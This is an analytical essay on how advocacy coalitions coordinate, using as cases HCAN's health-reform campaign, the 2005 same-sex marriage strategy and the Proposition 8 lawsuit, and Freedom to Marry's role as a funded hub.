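HCAN united around demanding a public option, a government-run insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. Many health activists wanted single-payer insurance, in which the government covers everyone, while the leading Democrats had settled on subsidized private insurance. Both sides could support the public option, and Kirsch thinks the coalition could not have formed without it.

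Some single-payer supporters thought this gave away too much too early. In a Labor Notes article, the union leader Tom Leedham objected to starting a fight from one's compromise position. PNHP, a doctors' group that favors single-payer, reprinted the article. These critics may have been right, but a coalition that had opened by demanding single-payer would probably have lost the members who thought it couldn't pass.

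Other allies thought HCAN was asking for too much. Pelosi's senior health adviser, Wendell Primus, told Soskis that the public option had drawn attention away from subsidies and from expanding Medicaid, the government program for people with low incomes. In September 2009 HCAN's steering committee worried that the public option was also taking attention away from whether people could afford the new insurance. Kirsch replied that affordability was a risky subject for a public campaign, since opponents were already attacking the bill's cost, and that it was hard to get activists excited about subsidy percentages. HCAN did lobby on affordability, but more quietly.

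In December the Senate's Democratic leaders dropped the public option to get the votes they needed. On December 9 MoveOn, which sat on the steering committee, emailed its members that without the public option the bill would be "a huge giveaway to the insurance companies" (Hawaii Free Press, *UNRAVELING MoveOn.org denounces Democrats health care deal*, 2009). Howard Dean, a former chairman of the Democratic Party, wanted the bill changed or killed. *It's now Democrat vs. Democrat on health care* (MPR News, 2009) reported that the AFL-CIO and SEIU also attacked the bill, partly over a tax on expensive insurance plans, but did not call for its defeat. Kirsch took the same position, saying that his members were angry but would try to improve the bill in House-Senate negotiations (In These Times, *Union Leaders Attack Senate Health Bill, Push for Tougher Reforms*).

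It isn't clear that MoveOn had broken its agreement with the coalition. The principles it had signed included a public option, which the Senate was abandoning, and they didn't specify when members should stop demanding one. HCAN could not have done much to punish MoveOn anyway. It could withhold contract money from a state group, but steering committee members like MoveOn paid into the coalition, and HCAN would have lost money and volunteers by expelling one.

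People's World's *Health Care for America Now campaigns to finish reform right* reports that HCAN launched a new push for the public option with a message from 50 national organizations. In early January, HCAN spent $400,000 on an advertisement that the White House did not want, but by February it had given up the demand. A senior congressional aide told Soskis that progressives got other things in return, including more money for children's health insurance. Harold Pollack, who interviewed Kirsch for The Washington Post, thought they had given up the public option without getting anything for it.

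### How much credit HCAN can claim

Atlantic commissioned an evaluation of the campaign before the bill passed and awarded $170,000 for it in 2010, according to The Atlantic Philanthropies' *HCAN Evaluation*. Two consultants, Dan Cramer of Grassroots Solutions and Tom Novick of M+R Strategic Services, compared HCAN's plans with what it had done and interviewed nearly 70 people. They listed eight traits of successful advocacy, based on their earlier evaluations, and judged how far HCAN displayed them, a method Soskis describes as rather oblique.

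Cramer and Novick praised HCAN's principles, its use of existing state organizations and its work with friendly legislators. They thought its advertising had limited effect apart from a few targeted races, and they reported that its attempts to be both a White House partner and an outside critic had caused tension. They concluded that they could not measure HCAN's precise influence but could say "with certainty" that it was a major contributor to the law.

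Certainty seems unwarranted, because a campaign could have all eight traits without changing any votes, and many of the people best placed to describe HCAN's work had reasons to think well of it. The unflattering findings suggest that the evaluators were not just trying to please their client, but those findings are better evidence of how the coalition ran than of what it achieved.

Soskis had no stake in the campaign and was more cautious. He conducted 36 interviews but relied most on books by Kirsch and Stier, and he could not check some of their stories with congressional staff. He concluded that strong claims for any single HCAN initiative were hard to substantiate.

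He gave the most weight to cases where legislators' offices asked HCAN for help. Staff for Kathy Dahlkemper, a moderate Pennsylvania Democrat, would call to say that opponents were phoning more than supporters and that HCAN needed to get busy. During the protests at public meetings in the summer of 2009, other Democrats asked the coalition to fill seats. Stier says reform supporters outnumbered the protesters at about 40 of 44 events in Pennsylvania. Busy offices probably wouldn't have kept calling if they thought HCAN's help was useless, but their requests don't prove that it changed votes.

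A case from Colorado points the other way. Kirsch thought that constituent pressure had been crucial in winning over Representative Betsy Markey, but her press aide told Soskis that HCAN had very little to do with it. She had voted against the first House bill despite HCAN's efforts and supported the final one after the Senate made changes she wanted. Stier argues that HCAN did its best work by making it safe for legislators to vote as they already wished. If so, they might not notice its influence. That could well be true, but it is hard to test using legislators' accounts, because a legislator who denies HCAN's influence fits the theory as well as one who confirms it.

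Other explanations are at least as strong. Jonathan Oberlander, a health policy scholar, emphasized to Soskis that Democrats controlled Congress and broadly agreed on a plan. Others credited Pelosi's skill with votes. Many other groups were also campaigning alongside HCAN. HCAN generated more than 873,000 calls to Congress, but President Obama's own campaign organization made 1.5 million.

It is hard to know what HCAN's members would have done without coordinating. Kirsch argues that a national plan made their local work more effective, and that few state groups could have afforded a long campaign without HCAN's money. Soskis found the point about money persuasive but did not verify it by comparing groups' budgets before and after they joined. Stier drafted a proposal to match HCAN's weekly activity reports with legislators' votes, but never carried it out. HCAN probably helped a bill pass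 in a close vote, but nobody has shown that the bill would have failed without HCAN.

### Common defects and attempted remedies

ORS Impact, an evaluation firm, wrote its two reports on coalitions for the Public Welfare Foundation, which wanted to support criminal justice reform. One lists six factors that help coalitions start, such as shared beliefs, existing ties and outside threats. The other lists ten conditions for success, including shared goals, clear governance, adequate staff and shared power.

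The lists are sensible, but the evidence behind them is weak, so the reports are best read as a checklist of things to try. For the report on success, the researchers found articles with the AI tools Perplexity and ChatGPT, had another AI tool summarize them, and checked the summaries. They used 36 articles and kept the conditions that several sources mentioned, so the list shows which conditions are often mentioned rather than which have the largest effect. Many of the sources are how-to guides or studies of community health programs, and the method gives a careful study no more weight than a blog post. The formation report also shows signs of haste. It places a study of drug policy in Sweden, though its own reference list gives the title as an application to Swiss drug policy.

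Members of a coalition table tend to weaken their demands until everyone can accept them. The Health Reform Dialogue brought together consumer groups, insurers, drug companies and the American Medical Association. They hired a conflict-management firm and, Perry reported, produced dozens of proposals that all could endorse, such as subsidies for small businesses and investment in health-information technology. HCAN avoided this by leaving out the insurers and recruiting members around principles it had already written. The Global Health Technologies Coalition, one of ORS Impact's examples, adopted a membership application for the same purpose after its members' priorities began to diverge. But restricting membership makes a coalition less varied, and research that ORS Impact cites suggests that varied coalitions have broader effects, even though they are harder to coordinate.

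Another remedy is to leave bolder demands to groups outside the coalition. Mike Lux, a former White House aide, told The American Prospect that coalitions are cautious because some members always fear losing access. In early 2010, the Progressive Change Campaign Committee and two allies, working outside HCAN, helped recruit more than 120 legislators to push for the public option.

A fairly simple way to speed up a coalition table's decisions is to have a small committee make them and a paid staff carry them out. HCAN regrouped in late August 2009, after a month of hostile public meetings, and held about 150 demonstrations at insurance offices on September 22. A table that had to consult 1,000 members would not have been ready by then.

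But a small committee makes it easier for rich members to dominate. Convergence cites research showing that organizations with more resources are more likely to lead coalitions and control their decisions. It suggests rotating the leadership and giving partners equal roles on important committees. HCAN's lower cash price for some minority-led groups was a modest step in this direction. HCAN's size also caused resentment outside the coalition. Leaders of the Pennsylvania Health Access Network, which worked alongside HCAN, thought HCAN was taking all the credit for joint events. They left HCAN out of their published account of their own work on the law.

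The last defect is that some members sign and then do nothing. A list of 1,000 names doesn't show how many of those organizations made a phone call, though it may impress a legislator. Fees and assigned staff help keep steering committee members active, and regular progress reports can embarrass inactive members. HCAN's contracts went furthest, because a state group that did no work could lose its funding. Stier saw the drawbacks in Pennsylvania, where he wrote that groups learned to favor events they could count over slower work with local officials and allies, and that all sides tended "to exaggerate accomplishments and capacity."

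## Shared strategy documents

A coalition table can direct only the groups that attend, and HCAN needed a large budget to hold its members together for less than two years. Organizations that expect to work alongside one another for decades, and alongside people who will never attend a meeting, sometimes write a plan and ask one another to accept it.

Writing a strategy down helps most with keeping its steps in order. Meetings work well for deciding what to do this month, but if a lawsuit should come only after ten states have changed their laws, someone has to remember that years later, when many of the people who agreed to it have moved to other jobs. A written plan also gives a group a reason to turn work down. A legal organization that refuses a sympathetic client can look timid, and it can refuse more easily if its allies have agreed that such cases should wait. Groups that never attend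 the meetings can read the plan and adjust to it. This is still tacit coordination, but the plan gives them better information than hiring or press releases do. Funders can use the plan to compare what happened with what the groups predicted.

A complete plan should set out a goal, a theory of how to reach it, a series of steps, who will do each step, and when the groups will reconsider the plan. Allies can leave the last two vague and still feel that they have agreed. American gay-rights groups did so in 2005, when they wrote a plan to win marriage for same-sex couples.

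### The 2005 marriage plan

In late 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Opponents responded in 2004 with 13 ballot measures that wrote marriage bans into state constitutions. The gay-rights movement failed to block any of them, as Issenberg wrote in *March 25, 2010* (2021). Eleven passed in the November election, with about 70% of the vote on average. Some Democrats blamed same-sex marriage for their loss of the presidential race, and some leading gay-rights groups wanted to retreat from the issue. Soskis, the historian who studied HCAN, describes what followed in *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (2018), a case study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker.

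In February 2005 funders and the leading organizations met in Denver at the offices of the Gill Foundation, which gives to gay-rights causes. In one account, a foundation official shut the doors and said nobody was leaving until they had a plan. In other accounts, the activists took more of the initiative. In May the foundation paid for a ten-person working group to meet for two days in Jersey City. On June 21 the group produced a 15-page paper, *Winning Marriage: What We Need to Do* (Adams, Bonauto, Broaddus and colleagues, 2005). Matt Coles of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did most of the drafting.

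Four of the ten came from legal groups: the ACLU, Lambda Legal, the National Center for Lesbian Rights, and Gay & Lesbian Advocates & Defenders (GLAD), which had won the Massachusetts case. The other six came from the Human Rights Campaign, the Task Force, the National Black Justice Coalition, Freedom to Marry (a small group that worked only on marriage), and two groups with roots in the states, the Equality Federation and Basic Rights Oregon. Some of the ten would have preferred not to lead with marriage. They agreed to do so because the public argument was already about marriage, and they didn't think they could shift it to another issue.

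The drafters' goal was marriage for same-sex couples in every state within 15 to 25 years. Drawing on earlier civil rights struggles, they argued that Congress and the Supreme Court rarely set a new norm for the whole country but are much readier to impose a widely accepted one on the last states that hold out. They concluded that the movement should win over the public and a good number of states before seeking a national decision. They worried that even an early Supreme Court victory might push Congress to send the states a constitutional amendment banning same-sex marriage. Fighting the amendment would take up all their effort for five to seven years.

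They set an intermediate target, known as 10-10-10-20, for 15 to 20 years out. Ten states would have marriage, and ten would have civil unions, which give couples nearly all the same state-level rights under another name. Ten more would have something weaker, such as limited partnership registries or antidiscrimination laws. In the other 20, the aim was a better climate of opinion. The drafters sorted the states into these categories to show that the target was realistic, and they warned that the lists were not predictions. (The lists were certainly rough. Florida and Nebraska each appear twice, and Nevada is missing.)

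Under the plan, lawyers would seek marriage rights in state courts where they had the best chance of winning and where opponents would find a ruling hardest to overturn by amendment. They would try to lose as few cases as possible, since judges notice trends. Lobbyists would try to win marriage rights in some legislatures too, to answer the charge that these rights were the work of activist judges. In less friendly states, both lawyers and lobbyists would pursue basic protections, such as health and pension benefits for couples.

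Public education was the largest task and the one the movement was least ready for. The drafters wanted to persuade the undecided middle, get existing supporters to care more, and explain to gay people why marriage mattered. They pointed out that most existing research dealt with defeating particular ballot measures, not changing minds about marriage. They also wanted field organizers in nearly every state and the ability to help friendly politicians and hurt hostile ones.

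The paper was much less definite about roles. It matched tasks to courts, legislatures and voters but did not assign them to named organizations. The drafters suggested organizing the campaign as either a staffed collaboration of existing groups or a new independent organization, and left the choice for later. Issenberg explains that in 2005 the established groups were unwilling to give up their position to what they saw as a rival. They did not make Freedom to Marry the hub until March 2010, when many of the same people met again near Boston.

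The drafters had no fixed rule for revising the plan and never settled when to go to the federal courts. According to a footnote, some thought they would need the support of a majority of Americans and full legal protection for couples in half the states, while others thought less might be enough. They all agreed that they needed more than they had. That agreement was enough for 2005 but would not settle a later argument.

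The paper's goals have dates, so readers can check them, as BuzzFeed News did in *The 2005 Decision To Go Forward With The Fight For Marriage Equality* (2015).

| Goal in the 2005 paper | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep marriage in Massachusetts | Kept |
| Add two or three marriage states in four to five years | Added Connecticut, Iowa, Vermont, New Hampshire and Washington, DC, by the start of 2010 |
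| Defeat the expected ballot measure in California | Lost in November 2008 |
| Win all the ballot fights in moderate states by 2010 | Lost in Maine in 2009 |
| Lose as few court cases as possible | Lost in New York, Washington State and Maryland |
| Have ten marriage states in 15 to 20 years | Had 12 in eight years |

The sorting of states proved more accurate than the timetable. Of the 12 states that allowed same-sex marriage in early June 2013, seven were on the drafters' list for marriage and five on their list for civil unions.

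### The federal lawsuit that the plan could not stop

The paper was not binding, but the organizations that accepted it mostly followed it for several years. By July 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gays Engaged in a Battle for Hearts, Minds*, the major groups had made public persuasion their top priority, though they might have done that anyway after so many defeats. The legal groups kept asking state courts for marriage and did not ask federal courts to order it nationwide.

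They also tried to guide people who had never heard of the plan. When California's Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in 2008, couples from other states were likely to marry there and then sue at home for recognition. In June, eight of the ten organizations and the media advocacy group GLAAD issued a public memo urging couples not to sue. They revised it in May 2009 as the ACLU's *Make Change, Not Lawsuits*, which presents the same sequence as the 2005 paper in plain language and suggests alternatives to suing, such as asking an employer to cover a spouse.

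In November 2008 California voters passed Proposition 8, which amended the state constitution to ban same-sex marriage. Chad Griffin, a political consultant who had worked against the measure, set up the American Foundation for Equal Rights to challenge it in federal court. He hired Theodore Olson, a prominent conservative lawyer, who brought in David Boies, his Democratic opponent in the case that decided the 2000 presidential election. They filed *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* on May 22, 2009.

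The nine groups released the revised memo five days later, on the day Olson and Boies announced the suit. An ACLU official told The Washington Times (2009) that the memo was not a specific response to the suit, but he called the suit ill-advised. A companion statement, the ACLU's *Why the Ballot Box and Not the Courts* (2009), was plainly aimed at any federal challenge to Proposition 8.

The groups argued, first, that the Supreme Court would probably rule against them, because it seldom gets far ahead of public opinion or of the law in most states. In Dorf on Law's *Courting Backlash* (2009), the law professor Michael Dorf counted only two justices likely to strike down a ban on same-sex marriage. Second, the groups thought a loss would last, since the Court had taken 17 years to overrule its 1986 decision upholding laws against gay sex. Third, they thought a loss would hurt them in other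 cases. Early defeats in Arizona and Indiana had already hurt them in New York, Washington and Maryland, where judges borrowed the reasoning. A bad ruling on marriage could also harm gay people in disputes over parenting or jobs.

They did not object to every federal suit. GLAD had recently challenged part of the Defense of Marriage Act, a 1996 law under which the federal government refused to recognize same-sex marriages. GLAD was asking only for federal recognition of marriages a state had already approved, so a win would leave other states' bans in place.

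The New Yorker article *A Risky Proposal* reports the reasons Griffin and Olson gave (Talbot 2010). Griffin thought that nobody's constitutional rights should depend on a majority vote, and that ballot campaigns meant always fighting on the opponents' ground. Olson pointed out that people had told Martin Luther King to wait too. Their best argument, about coordination, was that any couple with a lawyer could bring a federal case, so sooner or later someone would. "If there's going to be a case, let it be us," Olson said, since he had the money, a team of 15 to 20 lawyers and long experience before the Court.

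The legal groups compared suing now with suing later and thought waiting looked better, while Griffin and Olson compared a well-run suit with a badly run one brought by somebody else. If Griffin and Olson were right that a suit was coming anyway, nobody could enforce the plan's sequence. The groups may have partly agreed, since they had written a memo urging others not to sue. But they also noted in the memo that the few earlier federal marriage cases had all failed without closing off the state-by-state route.

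The plan's supporters had few ways of stopping Griffin. He had asked the ACLU and Lambda Legal to join him, and they had declined. He looked for money at a gathering of Tim Gill's donor network, where Gill criticized the idea as naive. Griffin then raised $3–5 million in seed money from Hollywood donors. He also had his own plaintiffs and lawyers, so he needed nothing that the plan's supporters could withhold. An unwelcome lawsuit can harm allies more than unwelcome lobbying because it can set a bad precedent for all of them.

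Once the suit was under way, the legal groups had more to gain by influencing it than by opposing it. Burroway (2009) reports in *Three Pro-Gay Groups Respond To AFER's Letter* that they had been discussing strategy with the suit's lawyers. In June, three of them filed a brief on the plaintiffs' side, and Lambda Legal's lawyer insisted that Griffin's foundation reword a press release that called the brief "supporting." On July 8 they asked to join the case as a party. Griffin refused and, in a letter posted by Box Turtle Bulletin (2009), accused them of having "unrelentingly and unequivocally acted to undermine this case." The judge rejected their request in August, but they still helped Olson's team prepare for the trial.

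The trial began in January 2010, and the judge struck down Proposition 8 that year. In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the measure's defenders had no standing to appeal, so the judge's decision stood. The suit restored same-sex marriage in California, the largest state on the drafters' list, but did not establish a right to it anywhere else.

The same day, the Court struck down the key part of the Defense of Marriage Act by 5 to 4 in *United States v. Windsor*. Roberta Kaplan, who represented Edie Windsor, wondered whether the justices would have written so broadly without the California case in front of them. That case may have influenced them, but nobody can check. Soskis also thinks the foundation's prodding probably led Vice President Joe Biden to endorse same-sex marriage in May 2012. President Obama endorsed it three days later.

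The Court issued neither the damaging ruling that the groups had feared nor the national one that Olson wanted and expected. The groups were probably right that the Court wasn't ready in 2009, since it avoided the question even in 2013. But during the four years the case took, the number of states where same-sex couples could marry rose from three to 12, and by the time the Court ruled, polls showed majority support. The state-by-state campaign may have protected the lawsuit from the danger that the campaign's leaders had warned about, so the lack of a damaging ruling doesn't show that Griffin's gamble was a good one.

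*Windsor* was also partly the work of outsiders. When Edie Windsor first looked for help, leading gay-rights organizations told her it was the wrong time for the movement. Kaplan took the case for free and later invited the ACLU to join. The written plan had given organizations a reason to turn down the case, as such plans are meant to do, but the movement turned out to need that case.

### How much the plan explains the 2015 ruling

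On June 26, 2015, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. The ruling came ten years after the Jersey City meeting and at least five years ahead of schedule. Freedom to Marry has credited the movement's success to its national strategy, which closely resembles the 2005 plan. Many histories of the campaign repeat the claim.

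Soskis is more careful. He thinks the plan almost certainly had a significant effect, mainly by giving activists direction and confidence, and that it kept wavering groups from retreating after 2004. But he thinks much of its apparent power comes from hindsight. The campaign departed from the plan in several ways, and he leaves open whether those departures show that it mattered little or that it sped things up. He reviewed published accounts, many of them written by participants, and did no interviews.

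Public opinion is the most obvious rival explanation. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 35% in 1999, well before the plan existed, and approval of same-sex relationships tripled over three decades. In early 2010 two academics, Patrick Egan and Nathaniel Persily, expected majority support for marriage within five years, as younger people replaced older ones and others changed their minds. By 2015 support had reached 63%, according to Freedom to Marry's *The Roadmap to Victory*. The campaign might account for some of the difference between a bare majority and 63%. But Egan and Persily could not have assumed that campaigning would stop, so their forecast doesn't estimate what would have happened without it.

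There is some direct evidence that public education worked. In one California test, researchers ran an advertisement about gay couples for a week in one county but not in a comparison county. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 11 points in the first county and did not change in the second. In Maine, support rose from 47% in November 2009 to 53% in June 2011, after a year and a half of organizing, and voters approved same-sex marriage in 2012. The Maine figures have no comparison group, and neither result shows how long a message's effect lasts. Freedom to Marry dates its improved messages to around 2010, but a national poll first found majority support in August of that year, before most people could have heard them.

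The litigation followed the plan less closely. The drafters expected to win states through state courts and legislatures, and then to ask the federal courts to deal with the remaining states. They also expected that if 30 or more states passed constitutional bans, advocates would have to repeal many of them before going to federal court. North Carolina passed the thirtieth in May 2012, and as of June 2015 voters had not repealed any. After *Windsor*, lawyers challenged the bans in court instead of waiting for repeals. By the end of 2013, more than 40 suits were pending in 20 states, and a federal judge had struck down the ban in Utah, which had no strong grassroots movement.

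This makes one of Freedom to Marry's comparisons misleading. The group notes that same-sex couples could marry in 37 states when the Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide, much as 34 states had ended their bans on interracial marriage before the Court struck down the rest in 1967. But court rulings added most of the last 25 of those 37 states, 16 of them in a single week of October 2014. Many of these state victories came from the federal courts, although they were supposed to prepare the way for a federal ruling.

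Still, the first 12 states may have mattered a great deal. Justice Anthony Kennedy mentioned the states that had recently changed their laws in his *Windsor* opinion, and he later wrote the 5–4 decision in *Obergefell*. The historian Nathaniel Frank, whose book Soskis relied on heavily, thinks the gradual approach was critical in overcoming Kennedy's worry about moving too fast. If he is right, it was enough for the plan to influence one justice. But the private lawyers also mattered, because they started the lawsuits in three of the four states whose cases made up *Obergefell*. The four national legal groups then joined, each taking part in at least one of the cases.

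It is also easy to give the plan too much credit. Evan Wolfson, the founder of Freedom to Marry, was one of the ten people in Jersey City, and his organization signed the 2009 statement against a federal suit. Three years later, in *Where Perry Fits in the National Strategy*, he called the case an attempt to accelerate the plan's last stage and hoped it would prove at least a partial contribution. That was a sensible way to treat an ally. But if a successful suit counts as part of the strategy even though it broke the sequence, no outcome could count as evidence against the strategy. It is more defensible to say that the plan helped keep the groups together and win the early states, which made the later court victories more likely, though nobody has shown that the ruling would have come later without the plan.

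### Publishing the plan or keeping it secret

Issenberg describes the Jersey City talks as secret, while Wolfson has insisted that the strategy was never secret. Both are more or less right. Freedom to Marry posted the general strategy on its website so that supporters could see how their work fitted in, but the 2005 paper stayed private until BuzzFeed News published it on June 21, 2015, five days before the ruling.

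The parts that stayed private would have been useful to opponents. The drafters called Massachusetts the priority "on which all else depends," which would have more or less shown opponents where to attack. They admitted that a fight over a federal amendment would badly limit what else they could do. They also listed the states where they expected no legal recognition of couples for 20 years, which might have discouraged local activists there.

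"Make Change, Not Lawsuits" had to be public because the groups behind it didn't know the couples it was meant for. Opponents read it at once, and Baptist Press' *Gay activists reveal plan* summarized it for conservative readers in 2008. The following year Maggie Gallagher, the president of the National Organization for Marriage, mocked the groups for discovering the drawbacks of lawsuits only after winning several. But opponents learned little from the document, because the groups' behavior had already shown their strategy. The lawyer for the group behind Proposition 8 told The Washington Times that he was not surprised, because advocates of same-sex marriage had always avoided the federal courts.

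Publishing a plan does much more harm when the plan works only if its targets don't know about it. In March 2012 internal strategy memos of the National Organization for Marriage became public, and Freedom to Marry (2012) quoted from them in a press release. One plan was to recruit African American spokespeople against same-sex marriage and provoke its supporters into denouncing them as bigots. Supporters who had read the memo knew not to respond that way. A group also can't count on keeping such papers private, since a lawsuit can expose them. Olson and Boies obtained documents from the Proposition 8 campaign that its lawyers considered confidential, including a fundraising letter warning that if the measure lost, other states would "fall into Satan's hand."

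## Hub organizations and funders that assign roles

The 2005 marriage plan matched tasks to courts, legislatures and voters but did not assign them to particular organizations. The gay-rights groups could have kept dividing the work among themselves, put one group in charge, or set up a separate body to run the campaign. Organizations that cooperate on health care, policing or manufacturing face the same choice. In *Modes of Network Governance*, Provan and Kenis tried to predict when each arrangement works.

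### Three ways to run a network

A network here is a group of three or more legally independent organizations that work toward a common goal as well as their own. Nobody owns the network, so nobody can order its members to do anything.

Under shared governance, the members make decisions together, and no separate office represents them. Families USA's weekly meeting of health care groups worked roughly this way. In a network led by one member, that member coordinates the others while doing its own work, as a hospital might do for nearby clinics. Members can also hand the coordinating to a separate administrative body that has no other job, which may be a single facilitator or an office with a director, staff and board. HCAN came close to this, since its staff ran the campaign for a steering committee of members.

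Provan and Kenis expected the best form to depend on four conditions:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for network skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by members | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Led by one member | Thin, centered on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Run by a separate body | Moderate | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

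The number of members matters because each pair is a relationship that somebody may have to manage. Six organizations form 15 pairs, and 20 form 190. If all 20 deal with a central body instead, there are only 20 relationships to manage. The number of pairs grows quadratically, not exponentially as Provan and Kenis say. They thought shared governance would work best with fewer than six to eight members, a range that fits research on small groups, but they did not regard any number as exactly right.

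Members who govern a network together have to trust one another, while members of a network led by one organization mostly need to trust the leader. A network run by a separate body needs a level of trust among members somewhere in between, because they have to supervise that body together. Members can share goals without trusting one another. Two legal organizations, for example, may want the same ruling but distrust each other because they compete for donors. Members who only partly agree on goals may do better with a leader who can make the decisions they can't, although Provan and Kenis doubted that such a network would last.

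Network skills are those the joint work requires, such as raising money, resolving conflicts and dealing with government. Under shared governance, the members have to supply these skills themselves, and they may not have them. A leading member may have the wrong skills for the network and be reluctant to pay for the skills it lacks. A separate body can hire people who have them.

When everyone takes part in decisions, people burn out and a few members end up doing most of the work, but centralizing has drawbacks too. A leader speeds things up, but the other members may lose interest, and the network may come to serve the leader's needs. Members can also feel left out when a central office handles all communication with funders and officials. Provan and Kenis thought centralizing was hard to reverse, since a network that shares governance can adopt either central form but has fewer choices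 afterward.

Researchers have hardly tested this theory. *Modes of network governance revisited*, by Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, reviewed 184 empirical studies that cite the original article. Only six considered all four conditions, and the reviewers called the evidence on the conditions "small and primarily anecdotal." Among 47 studies of effectiveness, the two central forms were associated with success more often than shared governance was. But the central forms would probably have had more successes even if they worked no better, because they were studied far more often. Of the studies that looked at just one of the three forms, 85 were about a central form and 12 were about shared governance. The largest share of the studies dealt with health and social services, not advocacy. Kenis co-wrote both the original article and the review, though the review is not very favorable to the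 theory.

### How Freedom to Marry became the hub

Freedom to Marry owed its start to a foundation, the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund. In 2000 the fund asked Evan Wolfson, then a lawyer at Lambda Legal, how it could best support gay rights, though accounts differ on who approached whom. Wolfson replied that no organization worked only on marriage. The fund offered $10 million over several years if other donors would match it. They would not, so it gave $2.5 million, according to Soskis, who could not confirm some of these figures. Freedom to Marry became independent in 2003, and until 2009 it had only about five employees and took in $1.2–1.5 million a year.

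An organization that small could advise others but do little itself. Freedom to Marry wrote in its history of the campaign that it had to "cajole other organizations to step up." After the ballot defeats in California and Maine, Wolfson wrote a paper that called the movement's approach "cobbled-together" and proposed a much larger Freedom to Marry. In March 2010, officials from the leading groups met in Somerville, Massachusetts, to revise the 2005 plan. According to Issenberg, they kept its gradual approach, but so many states had written bans into their constitutions that the movement now needed an organization able to fight ballot measures anywhere in the country. They also decided to put more effort into moving national opinion. The biggest change was to make Freedom to Marry the hub, with political support from the other groups and enough donations to pay for strong campaigns.

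The established groups had refused to give way in 2005. They probably changed their minds mainly because of five years of lost ballot measures, but funding may also have played a part. Wolfson later recalled that several of his foundation supporters had urged him to expand. A group that objected might have had to argue with its own funders.

Freedom to Marry then grew quickly. Soskis gives its revenue as $2.5 million in 2010, $4.9 million in 2011, $8.5 million in 2012 and a peak of $12.2 million in 2014. Its staff grew to between 30 and 40, depending on the account. Marc Solomon, who had defended same-sex marriage in Massachusetts, became national campaign director. Thalia Zepatos, a veteran of state ballot campaigns, took charge of research and messaging, and other new employees ran digital work and an office in Washington.

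Freedom to Marry had features of both of Provan and Kenis's central forms. Like a leading member, it had its own donors and history and had taken part in the shared plan, but it worked only on the common goal, as a separate administrative body would. Their theory suggests a reasonable explanation for why shared governance had gone badly, though such explanations are easy to find after the event. The ten groups behind the 2005 plan already exceeded the theory's threshold of six to eight, and fighting ballot measures across the country required skills that few of them had.

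### What the hub did for state campaigns

*The Marriage Movement's Secret Weapon*, by Zepatos and Hatalsky, describes how Freedom to Marry began by persuading many organizations to share the results of polls and focus groups on marriage that they had paid for and kept private. Lanae Erickson Hatalsky worked for Third Way, a think tank that was among the first to share. Lisa Grove, a pollster, reviewed more than 85 studies and found that talking about rights put off undecided voters because it reinforced their suspicion that gay couples didn't understand what marriage was about. These voters responded better when they heard that gay couples wanted the same lifelong commitment as other couples.

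Freedom to Marry then formed the Marriage Research Consortium, in which national and state groups met privately every month for more than four years. They showed one another draft polls and shared findings as they came in. Several hired Grove and let her use what she learned from one client in her work for the next. If Basic Rights Oregon heard something promising in a focus group, a national organization could test it in its next poll. A group working alone would have had to pay for both the focus group and the poll, and might not have known that another group had already tested the idea.

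State groups got the results through Why Marriage Matters, a public education campaign that more than 30 organizations joined. It supplied sample advertisements, videos, graphics and tool kits. Wolfson and a colleague wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that activists at any level could also use other services, including a press room, a digital action center, and research on field organizing and on opponents. Freedom to Marry also passed on some of the money it raised. Soskis quotes one of its representatives as saying that it aimed to be a "funding engine" whether the money went through Freedom to Marry or directly to other groups.

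The hub's leaders favored a tight structure in states where a vote was coming. A list of lessons posted by the book publisher UPNE (2015) recommends that organizers, communications staff and lobbyists all report to an experienced manager, with a small board overseeing the campaign. In New York in 2011, five organizations, including Freedom to Marry, combined their work in a coalition called New Yorkers United for Marriage. According to a participant's account in Ms. Magazine, a core group spoke by phone at 8:30 every morning during the last few weeks. Five organizations are few enough to govern themselves under Provan and Kenis's theory, so the movement had, in effect, placed a small coalition inside a large network with a hub.

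State groups kept much of their freedom over what they said. Zepatos and Hatalsky report that the hub gave them drafts, transcripts and detailed poll results so they could test the messages locally and find their own people to deliver them. Opponents, by contrast, reused the same advertisements from state to state. Hub staff would naturally describe the arrangement this way, but a state director might remember it differently.

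State organizations had less freedom over whether and when to campaign, at least if they wanted help paying for it. After 2010 the main group of marriage funders, working with Freedom to Marry, began asking them for polls showing enough support and a detailed education plan before giving them money. A state group could still campaign without that money. Freedom to Marry therefore helped decide whether a state was ready, in addition to helping the state group with its messages.

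In November 2012 supporters of same-sex marriage won ballot contests in Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington, after about 30 defeats over the previous decade. Soskis thinks the research behind the new messages may be the strongest evidence that philanthropy made a difference, but he could not separate its effect from the general growth in support for same-sex marriage. The funders were also choosing their states more carefully by then, and a campaign that concentrates on states with favorable polls should win more often even if its advertisements have no effect.

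### How funders assign roles

A funder can coordinate organizations' work without ever having them meet. Arranging the roles of organizations one doesn't own is called orchestration, and a grant is probably the simplest tool for it.

The earlier example of two groups that both want to lobby shows how a grant can work. Each got 12 if both lobbied, but a group that protested instead got only 10, so neither volunteered to protest. Suppose a funder offers only group A a grant worth 3 if it protests. If B lobbies, A now gets 13 by protesting, compared with 12 by lobbying, and B does better by lobbying whatever A does. The groups take different roles without talking, and the funder spends 3 to produce a split worth 4 more in total. The funder has to name the recipient because, if the offer were open to both groups, they would again have to guess which of them should take it.

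The simplest way for funders to assign roles is to choose whom to support. From 1973 to 2010, 38% of foundation money for gay-rights work went to 20 organizations, which must have strongly affected which groups could afford lawyers and lobbyists. After 2004, a few rich gay donors were frustrated with the national groups, which they saw as timid, and often gave directly to state groups instead.

Funders can also pool their money. In March 2004 several foundations, including Gill, Haas, Ford and Open Society, set up the Civil Marriage Collaborative and housed it at the Proteus Fund, a charity. In its first year it made 19 grants, worth $935,000, to 17 organizations in ten states. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors counts 11 founding members and, later, 14. Over 11 years they put more than $20 million through the pool, about 13% of the $153 million they invested in the cause. The funders also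 used what they learned there when making their own grants, which may have mattered more than the pool.

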